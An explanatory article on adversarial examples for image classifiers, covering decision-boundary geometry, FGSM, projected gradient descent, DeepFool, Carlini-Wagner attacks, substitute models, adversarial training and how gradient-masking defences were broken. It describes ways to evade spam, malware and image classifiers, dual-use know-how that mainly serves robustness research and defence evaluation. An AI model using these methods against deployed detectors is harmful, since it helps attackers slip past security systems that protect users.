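# Adversarial examples as probes of decision boundaries: projected gradient descent, substitute models and transfer between classifiers

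## Classifiers, decision boundaries and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its true class has not changed. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), reproduces a well-known case in which the image-recognition network GoogLeNet correctly labels a photograph of a panda. After someone adds a pattern too faint to notice, the network labels the same photograph "gibbon" with high confidence.

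Security researchers study adversarial examples because attackers want to use them against spam filters, malware detectors and face-recognition systems. The examples are also useful for studying the model itself. The original image and the altered image lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary, where the model's answer changes, so each adversarial example gives some information about where that boundary is.

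### Class scores, loss and the input gradient

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers x and returns one score f_k(x) for each class k. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each input is a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, represented as a list of 784 brightness values that are usually scaled from 0 to 1. In a neural network, the raw scores are called logits. A final step, the softmax, exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. This gives positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it never changes the predicted class.

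Training adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the function, to reduce a loss. The loss L(x, y) for an input x with true class y is high when the model gives y a low probability, and is usually minus the logarithm of that probability. Training a network involves computing how the loss changes with each weight. The same calculation, with the weights held fixed, gives the input gradient ∇ₓL(x, y), which describes how the loss changes with each entry of x. For an MNIST digit, the gradient has 784 components, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel brightens. Gradients of a class score, or of the difference between two scores, can be computed the same way.

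The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest class scores are equal. A tie between lower-ranked classes, such as the fourth and fifth, does not change the prediction. The boundary is a property of the model. A good digit classifier has a boundary near where 3s actually shade into 8s, but training does not guarantee that the two match everywhere, and adversarial examples lie in the regions where they differ.

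### What counts as a small change

Researchers usually measure the size of a change r with one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry, so under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03, every pixel can change by up to 0.03, or about eight grey levels on a 0–255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The limit, written ε, is called the perturbation budget.

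Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, argues that a perturbation budget is meant to give confidence that the true class has stayed the same without asking a person to label every altered image, not to make the change invisible to people. Some norms do this badly. Goodfellow compared MNIST digits and found a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart in ℓ2, while a 4 covered in random noise, still plainly a 4, was 4.8 away from the original. An ℓ2 budget large enough to allow the noise would therefore also allow a real change of digit. In ℓ∞, the noisy 4 was 0.3 from the original, while the closest pair of different digits was 0.76 apart.

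Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", now prefers a broader definition that includes any input designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it is a slightly altered clean image. The narrower definition, which limits the size of the change, suits the study of decision boundaries because it ties each example to a nearby clean image.

### The distance to a boundary

With two classes and a linear model, the distance to the boundary has an exact formula. Let f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant, and let the sign of f decide the class. The boundary is where f(x) = 0. Adding r to the input x changes f by exactly w·r, so the distance from x to the boundary is the length of the smallest r for which w·r = −f(x).

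Suppose f(x) is positive and each coordinate can move by up to ε, the budget in ℓ∞. Then f falls most when every coordinate moves by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers f by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), or ε‖w‖₁. The point reaches the boundary when this fall equals f(x), so the distance is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁. In ℓ2, f falls most when the point moves straight against w, which lowers f by ε‖w‖₂, so the distance is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. Both are cases of a lemma in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020), which gives the distance in the ℓp norm as |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm, so ℓ2 is its own dual and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1.

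At the point (2, 1), the function f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 equals 6 + 4 − 2 = 8. Its weights, (3, 4), have ℓ2 norm 5 and ℓ1 norm 7.

- In ℓ2 the distance is 8/5 = 1.6. The change is (−0.96, −1.28), and it lands on (1.04, −0.28).
- In ℓ∞ the distance is 8/7 ≈ 1.14. Both coordinates fall by 1.14, and the change lands on about (0.86, −0.14).

Both landing points give f = 0, so both lie on the decision boundary. They are different points because the nearest point on the boundary depends on the norm used to measure distance.

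For more than two classes, f becomes the difference between the scores of the current class and a rival. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) computes this distance for every rival class and takes the smallest. Because a neural network is not linear, the method treats it as linear around the current point, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. On two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the changes it found averaged 0.27% and 0.19% of the length of the image vector. These are upper limits on the true distance, because the method is greedy and may miss a smaller change that also crosses the boundary.

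Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that the linear behaviour of neural networks is the main cause of adversarial examples. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, make a more limited claim, that the boundary of a modern image classifier is approximately flat near real images. Their evidence comes largely from slices through the boundary along random directions, so the boundary could still bend sharply in a few particular directions. Where the boundary is approximately flat, the gradient of f at the nearest boundary point takes the place of w.

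The linear picture also explains why random noise rarely crosses the boundary when a chosen change of the same length does. In d dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to w, so a step along it changes f only about 1/√d as much as an equally long step directly against w. To cross the boundary, noise must therefore be roughly √d times as long as the shortest change that does so. This factor is 28 for an MNIST digit and about 388 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

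### The discovery of adversarial examples

The earliest adversarial examples were made against linear spam filters. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a linear filter and leave the message readable. Biggio and Roli (2017) begin with this work in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, and object to the common habit of dating the field from the work on deep networks.

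Two groups independently began using gradients in 2013. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) started from an input that the classifier flagged, followed the gradient of its score downhill, and pulled the input back whenever it moved beyond a fixed distance from the original. Projected gradient descent, now the standard search, uses the same basic procedure. On MNIST, they altered a "3" until a linear classifier classified it as a "7", though it only weakly resembled one. Their more serious test was a detector of malicious PDF files that counted keywords. Removing content can break a PDF, so they only added keywords, and five to ten additions nearly always got a file past a linear detector. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to regions where the score is almost flat, which leave the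 search no gradient to follow, rather than to a greater distance from the boundary.

Biggio and colleagues looked for a confident mistake within a fixed distance, reasoning that an input only just over the boundary is easy to catch by shifting the threshold. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) instead looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel in its legal range. They approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. On MNIST, changes with a root mean square of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified.

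They also found, unexpectedly, that examples made to fool one network often fool others. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks of the same design on each. Examples made to fool the first network, with an average change of 0.062, produced an error rate of only 5.9% on the second, compared with 2.4% for noise of about the same size. When they scaled each change up to 0.1 without altering its direction, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. The same scaling raised the error rate from 26.2% to 98% on a network of a different design trained on the first half.

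An example that has barely crossed one network's boundary thus tends to fall short of the other's, and a longer step in the same direction often crosses both. The figures cover every test image, including the roughly 2% that the second network already got wrong, so they slightly overstate how many of its errors the changes caused. They also come from small, fully connected networks and simple digits. But the gap between 43% and 2.7% is far too wide for either limitation to explain.

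### Levels of access

A tester's options depend on their access to the classifier. White-box access, in which the tester has the weights and can compute the input gradient directly, permits the most thorough search.

A tester who sees only the class scores has to estimate the gradient by changing each pixel slightly in turn and measuring the change in score. Done naively, this takes 785 queries for a single gradient on an MNIST digit, one for the original image and one for each pixel. A tester who sees only the label learns even less from each query, since most small changes leave the label the same. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls methods for these two settings score-based and decision-based in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and classes both as "black-box". A tester who cannot query the model at all must make examples on another model and rely on transfer.

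Goodfellow complains that authors use "black box" for several of these situations without saying which. The term also overstates the attacker's ignorance. Biggio and Roli point out that someone attacking an unknown animal classifier still knows that its inputs are pixels and that its training data contained pictures of animals. That is often enough to assemble similar data and train a substitute. In the PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by the target detector, and evaded the detector almost as often as they had with full knowledge of it.

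### Three meanings of "reverse engineering"

Papers on this subject speak of reverse-engineering a classifier and mean at least three different things by it.

One goal is to locate the boundary near a particular input. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) introduced the phrase "adversarial classifier reverse engineering" for a task of this kind, in which a spammer who sees only labels looks for the smallest change that gets a message through. They said explicitly that they did not aim to learn the whole decision surface. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) dropped the name for that reason in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*. They studied classifiers in which one of the two classes fills a convex region, and showed that finding a change close to the smallest takes a number of queries polynomial in the dimension, whereas mapping the whole boundary can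 take exponentially many.

Copying a model can also mean imitating its behaviour over many inputs. The tester sends inputs to the model, records its answers and trains a substitute model on the inputs and answers. Goodfellow calls this model theft when it happens without permission. The tester measures success by how often the two models agree. The substitute need not have the same design or weights as the original.

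The most demanding meaning is to recover the weights. Lowd and Meek proved that for a linear classifier with continuous inputs, this can be done from labels alone, to any desired accuracy, with polynomially many queries. In the example above, starting from (2, 1), the label flips after x₁ has fallen by 8/3, or after x₂ has fallen by 2. These distances are in the ratio 4 to 3, so the weights are in the inverse ratio, 3 to 4. Labels cannot be used to tell whether the weights are 3 and 4 or 6 and 8, because doubling all the weights and the constant does not move the boundary. The ambiguity is greater in a deep network, because reordering the units of a hidden layer, along with their connections, also leaves every output the same.

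A single adversarial example gives only local knowledge of the boundary, and only part of that. Suppose a tester knows that the classifier above puts (2, 1) in one class and (0, 0) in the other. The boundary must then pass between them, so its ℓ2 distance from (2, 1) is at most √5 ≈ 2.24. The true distance is 1.6. The classifier g(x) = x₁ − 1 gives the same two labels, but its boundary is a vertical line at distance 1, and infinitely many other classifiers would also fit. Choosing among them requires more examples, a gradient, or many queries.

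## Finding the boundary near an input with projected gradient descent

A tester who can compute the input gradient knows, for every pixel, whether brightening it raises or lowers the loss. The simplest way to use this is to move every pixel at once, by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

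The sign function turns each positive entry of the gradient into +1 and each negative entry into −1.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, no other small step raises the loss more than the signed gradient step ε·sign(g), where g is the gradient. The reasoning is the same as for the ℓ∞ distance of a linear classifier, with g in place of the weights w, so the loss rises by about ε‖g‖₁. A pixel with a tiny derivative moves as far as one with a large derivative because the budget limits each pixel separately.

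The steepest direction depends on the norm, and Haldar and Song (2023) list it for each one in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*. In ℓ2, it is the gradient itself. In ℓ1, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, the whole step goes into the pixel with the largest derivative.

FGSM is exact for a linear model with two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean digits, and 99% after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25. FGSM is only approximate for a deep network, but one trained on all ten digits still misclassified 89.4% of the altered images at the same ε, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

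### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on the fact that the sum ε‖g‖₁ has one term for every entry of the input. If a linear classifier has n weights of average magnitude m, an FGSM step changes its score by εmn. The largest change to any one pixel stays at ε however large the image is, but the change in the score grows with n. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 192 times as many entries as an MNIST digit, so with weights of the same average size, the same ε moves the score 192 times as far. This explanation requires neither extreme nonlinearity nor overfitting, the causes proposed earlier.

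However, the score can also grow with the number of pixels, and the ℓ∞ distance depends on the score relative to ‖w‖₁. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) adds that moving x across the model's boundary produces an adversarial example only if x does not also cross the boundary between the true classes, so the true boundary has to be farther away than the model's.

Researchers dispute whether deep networks are linear enough for the argument to apply. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output either zero or their input unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a line in the FGSM direction crosses significantly more of these regions than a line in a random direction, and concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation.

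That conclusion seems too strong, because a path made of many short pieces can still be nearly straight. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured how the logit of the new class changes along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example. They used 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and found a correlation above 0.9 with a straight line. A correlation of that size leaves room for some bending, but it suggests that the linear picture is a fair approximation over short distances.

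Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, offer a different explanation. For a simple synthetic dataset in many dimensions, they proved a bound that links any model's error rate to the average distance to its nearest error. The networks they trained came close to this bound, so on that dataset a small amount of ordinary test error is enough to put a mistake near a typical input. They left open how far this applies to real images. Their explanation of why errors lie nearby is compatible with the linear one, which also explains how a single gradient can find them.

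### Projected gradient descent

One long step can miss the boundary if it bends within the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Biggio and colleagues used this kind of search in 2013, and its standard version comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD arguably the most widely used and powerful attack of its kind.

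Under an ℓ∞ budget, the procedure is as follows.

1. Start at a random point within the budget, by adding to each pixel a number drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point, and move every pixel by the step size α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the allowed set. Any pixel more than ε from its original value returns to that limit, and any pixel outside the range 0 to 1 returns to the nearest legal value.
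4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, checking whether the label has changed.
5. Restart from a new random point, and keep the best result from all the runs.

Each update is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))), where Π is the projection. The method increases the loss, which is equivalent to descending its negative. A targeted search instead lowers the loss for the chosen wrong class. With an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient instead of its sign, and the projection shortens any change longer than ε to length ε. FGSM is the special case with one step of size ε and no random start.

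The linear classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 gives f = 8 at the point (2, 1). In this example, the budget is ε = 1.2, the step size is 0.5, and there is no random start. Every step lowers both coordinates because both weights are positive.

| Step | Point before projection | Point after projection | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (2, 1) | 8 |
| 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | 4.5 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
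| 3 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.8, −0.2) | −0.4 |

The third step goes outside the budget, and the projection brings it back to the corner, where f is negative and the label has changed. With ε = 1.1, the third step ends at (0.9, −0.1), where f = 0.3 and the label is unchanged, and further steps return to the same corner. No other change within this budget can lower f further, because the largest possible drop is 7 × 1.1 = 7.7. On a linear model, a single FGSM step reaches the same corners.

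The difference appears when the boundary is curved, such as the parabola given by f(x) = 4 − 5x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂². Start at (0, 0), where f = 4, and set ε = 1. Raising either coordinate from there initially lowers f, so FGSM moves to (1, 1). But f is 4 there too, because the squared term adds back the 10 that the linear terms subtract. A shorter step in the same direction would also fail, since f never drops below 1.5 on that diagonal.

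With a step size of 0.5, PGD first moves to (0.5, 0.5), where f = 1.5. The partial derivative with respect to x₂ has changed sign at this point, so the next step raises x₁ and lowers x₂. That step reaches (1, 0), where f = −1 and the label has changed.

The same example shows how a fixed step size can fail. If the constant is 5.5 instead of 4, PGD again reaches (1, 0), but f is now 0.5 there. The next step goes to (1, 0.5), where f is also 0.5, and the search then alternates between these two points forever. Halving the step at (1, 0) takes the search to a point between them, (1, 0.25), which is an adversarial example because f = −0.125 there.

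### Choosing the loss, the step size and the number of steps

Most searches use cross-entropy, the usual training loss, but raising this loss is not quite the same as changing the predicted label. Suppose that at point A a three-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and the other two classes 0.30 each. At point B it gives the true class 0.45 and one other class 0.55. The loss is higher at A (0.92 against 0.80), but only B is an adversarial example.

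A margin loss avoids this mismatch. It is the largest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the true class. The loss is negative when the model classifies the input correctly, zero on the decision boundary and positive beyond it.

The choice of loss affects how strong the search is. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) compared losses on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ changes. They measured robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly after the search, so a lower figure means a stronger search. The best fixed-step version of PGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss.

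Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, attribute much of the weakness of cross-entropy to rounding. Its gradient shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident, and rounding then distorts the gradient or erases it. On one CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 79.12% when the attack used cross-entropy and 40.07% when it used the margin loss. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead the search even though there are adversarial examples nearby. But cross-entropy was slightly more effective than the margin loss on all five MNIST networks they tested, so it makes sense to run attacks with both.

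The step size and the number of steps together limit how far the search can move a pixel. From a random start near one edge of the budget, a pixel may need to move almost 2ε to reach the other edge. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST with ε = 0.3. These steps add up to 0.4, which is enough to reach either edge from the original image but not to cross the full width of 0.6. On a network they had trained to resist such changes, robust accuracy under this search was 93.2%. It fell to 91.8% with 100 steps, to 90.4% with 40 steps and 20 restarts, and to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

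With a fixed step size, the loss soon stops rising, so adding more steps helps less and less. Croce and Hein therefore start with a step of 2ε and check progress at set iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best value has stopped improving, they halve the step and continue from the best point so far. With cross-entropy as the loss, this schedule beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43 networks.

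Some methods, such as Frank-Wolfe, stay within the perturbation budget without projection. At each step, Frank-Wolfe finds the allowed point that would most increase a linear approximation of the loss and moves part of the way towards it. In *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025), its basic form reduced accuracy more than PGD did on all three types of model and both datasets tested.

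### From a fixed budget to a distance

Each PGD run tests one budget, so a tester can estimate the distance to the boundary by repeating it with different budgets. In the linear example, PGD fails at 1.1 and succeeds at 1.2. Bisecting this interval gives a success at 1.15 and a failure at 1.125, and further steps narrow it toward the true distance, 8/7 ≈ 1.143. On a neural network, the smallest successful budget is still an upper bound on the distance, but the largest failed budget does not give a lower bound, because the search can miss adversarial examples that exist within that budget.

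DeepFool searches directly for the distance to the boundary. Each step approximates f as linear around the current point x and moves to the nearest point where that approximation equals zero, by adding −f(x)∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂² to x. This is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. The steps often converge to a point on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the total change by 2% to cross it. They report that the method usually needs fewer than three steps.

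On the parabola above, with the constant 4, DeepFool moves to (0.4, 0.4), then to about (0.64, 0.26), and then to (0.68, 0.26), which is almost exactly on the boundary. That point is 0.72 from the start in ℓ2, and the nearest boundary point, (0.68, 0.18), is 0.71 away. DeepFool stops when it reaches the boundary and does not search along it for a closer point.

Using DeepFool, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found changes roughly two to three times smaller than those of FGSM on MNIST and CIFAR-10, measured in ℓ∞. The comparison is somewhat biased toward DeepFool, because DeepFool fitted the change to each image, while FGSM used one size for the whole test set, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of the images.

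Carlini and Wagner put more computation into getting closer. For a chosen wrong class t, they minimise

‖δ‖₂² + c · h(x + δ), where h(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

Here δ is the change to the input, Zᵢ is the logit of class i, and c and κ are constants. With κ = 0, the term h is positive until class t has the highest logit, then zero. Past the boundary, the search can only reduce the size of δ, which pulls the point back towards the boundary. With a larger κ, the search continues until the logit of class t leads by κ, which gives an example well inside the wrong class.

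The constant c balances the two aims. The search never crosses the boundary if c is too small, and it crosses early but lands farther from x than necessary if c is too large. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to look for the smallest c that works. When comparing objectives, they ran 20 rounds of up to 10,000 gradient steps each. To keep pixels between 0 and 1 without projection, they write each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and search over w. They also start from several random points near the image to reduce the chance of stopping at a poor solution.

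They tested seven versions of h. Replacing the logits in the margin with softmax probabilities cut the success rate on the hardest target class for each image from 100% to 18%. Probabilities barely change where a model is confident. With a loss based on probabilities, the average gradient was about one millionth near the original image and about one half at the closest adversarial example, so no single value of c worked along the whole path.

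The distances can be very small. In one extreme case on ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner made the Inception v3 network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Rounding an image to its 256 allowed brightness levels can undo such small changes, so they round the image, then adjust it if the original label has returned.

### The loss around a single image

Finding one adversarial example doesn't show how many others the search could have found. Mądry and colleagues studied this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no extreme outliers. The end points were far apart, at distances close to those expected between random points within the perturbation budget, and the angles between the perturbations were close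 to 90°.

On a linear model, every run would end in the same corner, just as every run from (2, 1) with ε = 1.2 ends at (0.8, −0.2). End points at right angles to each other mean that the signs of the gradient differ from one part of the budget to another. On a normally trained network, most end points are misclassified, so the boundary comes within ε of the image in many directions.

It is less clear whether these are separate pieces of boundary. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point, so some pairs may belong to one connected region of wrong answers. Part of the spread may also come from the random starts, because two random changes in hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles before the search begins, and a run can stop before it has moved every pixel to its limit.

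Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no method relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, because the final losses from its restarts fell in a narrow range. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since all the runs used the same step rule and could share the same fault. Croce and Hein tested an adaptive step size on networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained, and it reached a higher loss than every fixed step size they tried. PGD came close to the best attainable loss in these cases but did not reach it.

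### What one adversarial example establishes

If the attack succeeds, the size of the change is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. The tester can then find a crossing on the straight line between the original image x and the altered image x′ by repeatedly checking the label at the midpoint and keeping the half whose ends have different labels. Twenty halvings locate the crossing to within about a millionth of the line's length. In the linear example, the line from (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.2) crosses the boundary at about (0.86, −0.14), which is the nearest boundary point in ℓ∞.

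At the crossing, the gradient of the difference between the two highest scores is perpendicular to the boundary and so gives its local orientation. The change x′ − x is a poor substitute for this gradient because an ℓ∞ step keeps the signs of the gradient's entries but discards their relative sizes. In the example, the change is (−1.2, −1.2), while the perpendicular direction is (3, 4).

The new label is a class that the model assigns near x, but another class may be closer. The line from x to the adversarial example may also pass through a third class, so a tester can identify which classes meet at a crossing by comparing the labels on either side of it. To compare how close the other classes are, the tester can run a targeted search for each. Carlini and Wagner did this for all nine wrong classes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen at random for each image.

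When the step size is fixed, the number of PGD steps before the label changes is a rough measure of the distance to the boundary, unlike the loss. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD on a small network trained in three ways on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. Two versions trained on adversarial examples made with different budgets had quite different robust accuracies. Their average loss curves looked much alike, but they differed in the number of steps to failure. The evidence comes from one small architecture and one dataset.

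PGD can also reveal structure that the gradient at x does not show. *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (2026) uses PGD to trace the directions in which the loss rises most steeply. In networks whose input images had extra dimensions added, the loss was flat at the training point but could rise sharply a short distance away along those dimensions.

A successful search gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, which may be closer in another direction. A failed search establishes even less, because an adversarial example may still exist within the budget. Proving that none exists requires a lower bound on the distance, and Carlini and Wagner note that lower bounds are much harder to obtain than upper bounds.

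### Adversarial training

The same search can be used to move the boundary. Adversarial training trains a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem over the weights θ:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation finds the change to each training image that most increases the loss, and PGD approximates it. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, which keep their original labels. Training alternates between the two, running PGD for a few steps on each batch of images and then updating the weights as usual. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

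Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM losses, which cut its error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that this training does not protect against stronger searches when the budget is large. FGSM's single step produces a narrow range of altered images, and a network can learn to classify those correctly while remaining vulnerable to PGD.

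Adversarial training also requires a more complicated boundary, because the classifier has to separate the whole box of allowed changes around each training image, not just the images themselves. Small networks learned the ordinary task well enough, but when they were trained against PGD they ended up giving every image the same label.

With larger networks, Mądry and colleagues reached 98.8% accuracy on clean MNIST digits and 89.3% under their strongest PGD search at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10 they reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD at ε = 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The same CIFAR-10 architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so training for robustness lowered clean accuracy by about eight points.

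These robust accuracies count every image on which the search failed as correctly classified, so the true figures can only be the same or lower. They are also dated, and the best of the later adversarially trained networks that Yu and colleagues list correctly classifies 65.87% of CIFAR-10 images at the same budget under AutoAttack, an ensemble of searches that has become the standard test.

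## Checking that the search has not missed the boundary

When PGD finds no adversarial example within the budget, the boundary may lie farther away than ε, or the search may have missed it. The model's label stays the same in both cases. Many published defences (methods to make a classifier harder to fool) got good results because the search failed, so testers have to test the search as well as the model.

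### Why a search can fail near a boundary

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits z, and the weights come from the softmax probabilities p:

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + (the sum of pᵢ∇zᵢ over the wrong classes i)

When the model is almost certain of its answer, every weight in this sum is close to zero. Most networks run in single precision, which has no positive number smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so a weight below that becomes exactly zero.

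Suppose a two-class model has logits f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 and 0. At (2, 1), f is 8, the wrong class has probability 0.00034, and the gradient of the loss is −0.00034 × (3, 4). Although this gradient is small, PGD under an ℓ∞ budget uses only its signs, so it still crosses the boundary. Multiplying f by 20 leaves the boundary where it was, 1.14 away in ℓ∞, and changes no labels. But the first logit at (2, 1) is now 160, and the probability of the wrong class is about 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰, which rounds to zero. The gradient becomes (0, 0), and PGD starting from (2, 1) never moves. The margin loss has gradient (−60, −80) at the same point, and PGD using it crosses the boundary in three steps of 0.5.

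Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network for which the gradient was zero for almost every pixel. PGD with cross-entropy was ineffective against it until they divided the logits by a constant.

Some classifiers contain a step with no useful derivative. For example, if a classifier first rounds each pixel to one of a few levels, its output is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, get past such a step with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the classifier unchanged to get its output, but replace the step with a similar smooth function when they compute the gradient. Rounding changes a pixel only slightly, so the identity function can be used as the replacement. If rounding takes a pixel from 0.62 to 0.6, the search computes the classifier's gradient at 0.6 and applies it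 to the pixel at 0.62.

A classifier that resizes the image at random or drops random units causes a different problem. Each gradient applies to only one random draw, and the next draw may require a different change to the image. Athalye and colleagues average the gradient over several draws at every step, a method called expectation over transformation.

Long chains of computation can also spoil a gradient. Some defences run an optimisation loop to clean up the image before classifying it, and the derivative of the whole chain is the product of the derivatives of its stages. If each of fifty stages has a derivative of 0.5, the product is about 10⁻¹⁵.

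Finally, the search may have poor settings. It can stop short of the boundary if it takes too few steps, or jump back and forth if the steps are too large, as PGD did on the parabola. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say that 100 to 1,000 steps are generally enough for a gradient search on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at ε = 8/255, but they cite one case that took a million.

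### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences with unproven claims of white-box robustness, all from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking caused by the defence's design. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the budget set in each paper.

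| Method | Dataset | Obstacle to the search | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | No useful derivative | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | No useful derivative, randomness | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | No useful derivative | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Randomness | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Randomness | 0% |
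| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Long computation | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Long computation | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 15% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 at ten levels. Its designers wrote a special attack for these discrete inputs, which reduced accuracy to 50% at ε = 0.031, while BPDA reduced it to 0%. When they combined the encoding with adversarial training, accuracy was 80% under their own attack but 30% under BPDA, well below the 47% of adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training against the weaker attack, which did not make the network robust to a stronger one.

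In its original evaluation, random resizing was tested against attacks on a small fixed set of random patterns, and the strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy. An attack on a wider range of patterns was dismissed as computationally impossible, but a later attack that averaged over random draws reduced accuracy to zero.

Local intrinsic dimensionality was proposed as a way to detect adversarial examples, not as a defence. Defense-GAN, which was only partly broken, replaces each digit with the closest image that a generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect replacement step would leave unchanged. The actual step is imperfect and alters them, so the attack worked on only 45% of digits.

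### Checks on the search

A search with more freedom or more information should never do worse than one with less. If it does, the problem is in the search. Several items in Carlini and colleagues' checklist for evaluating defences are based on this principle.

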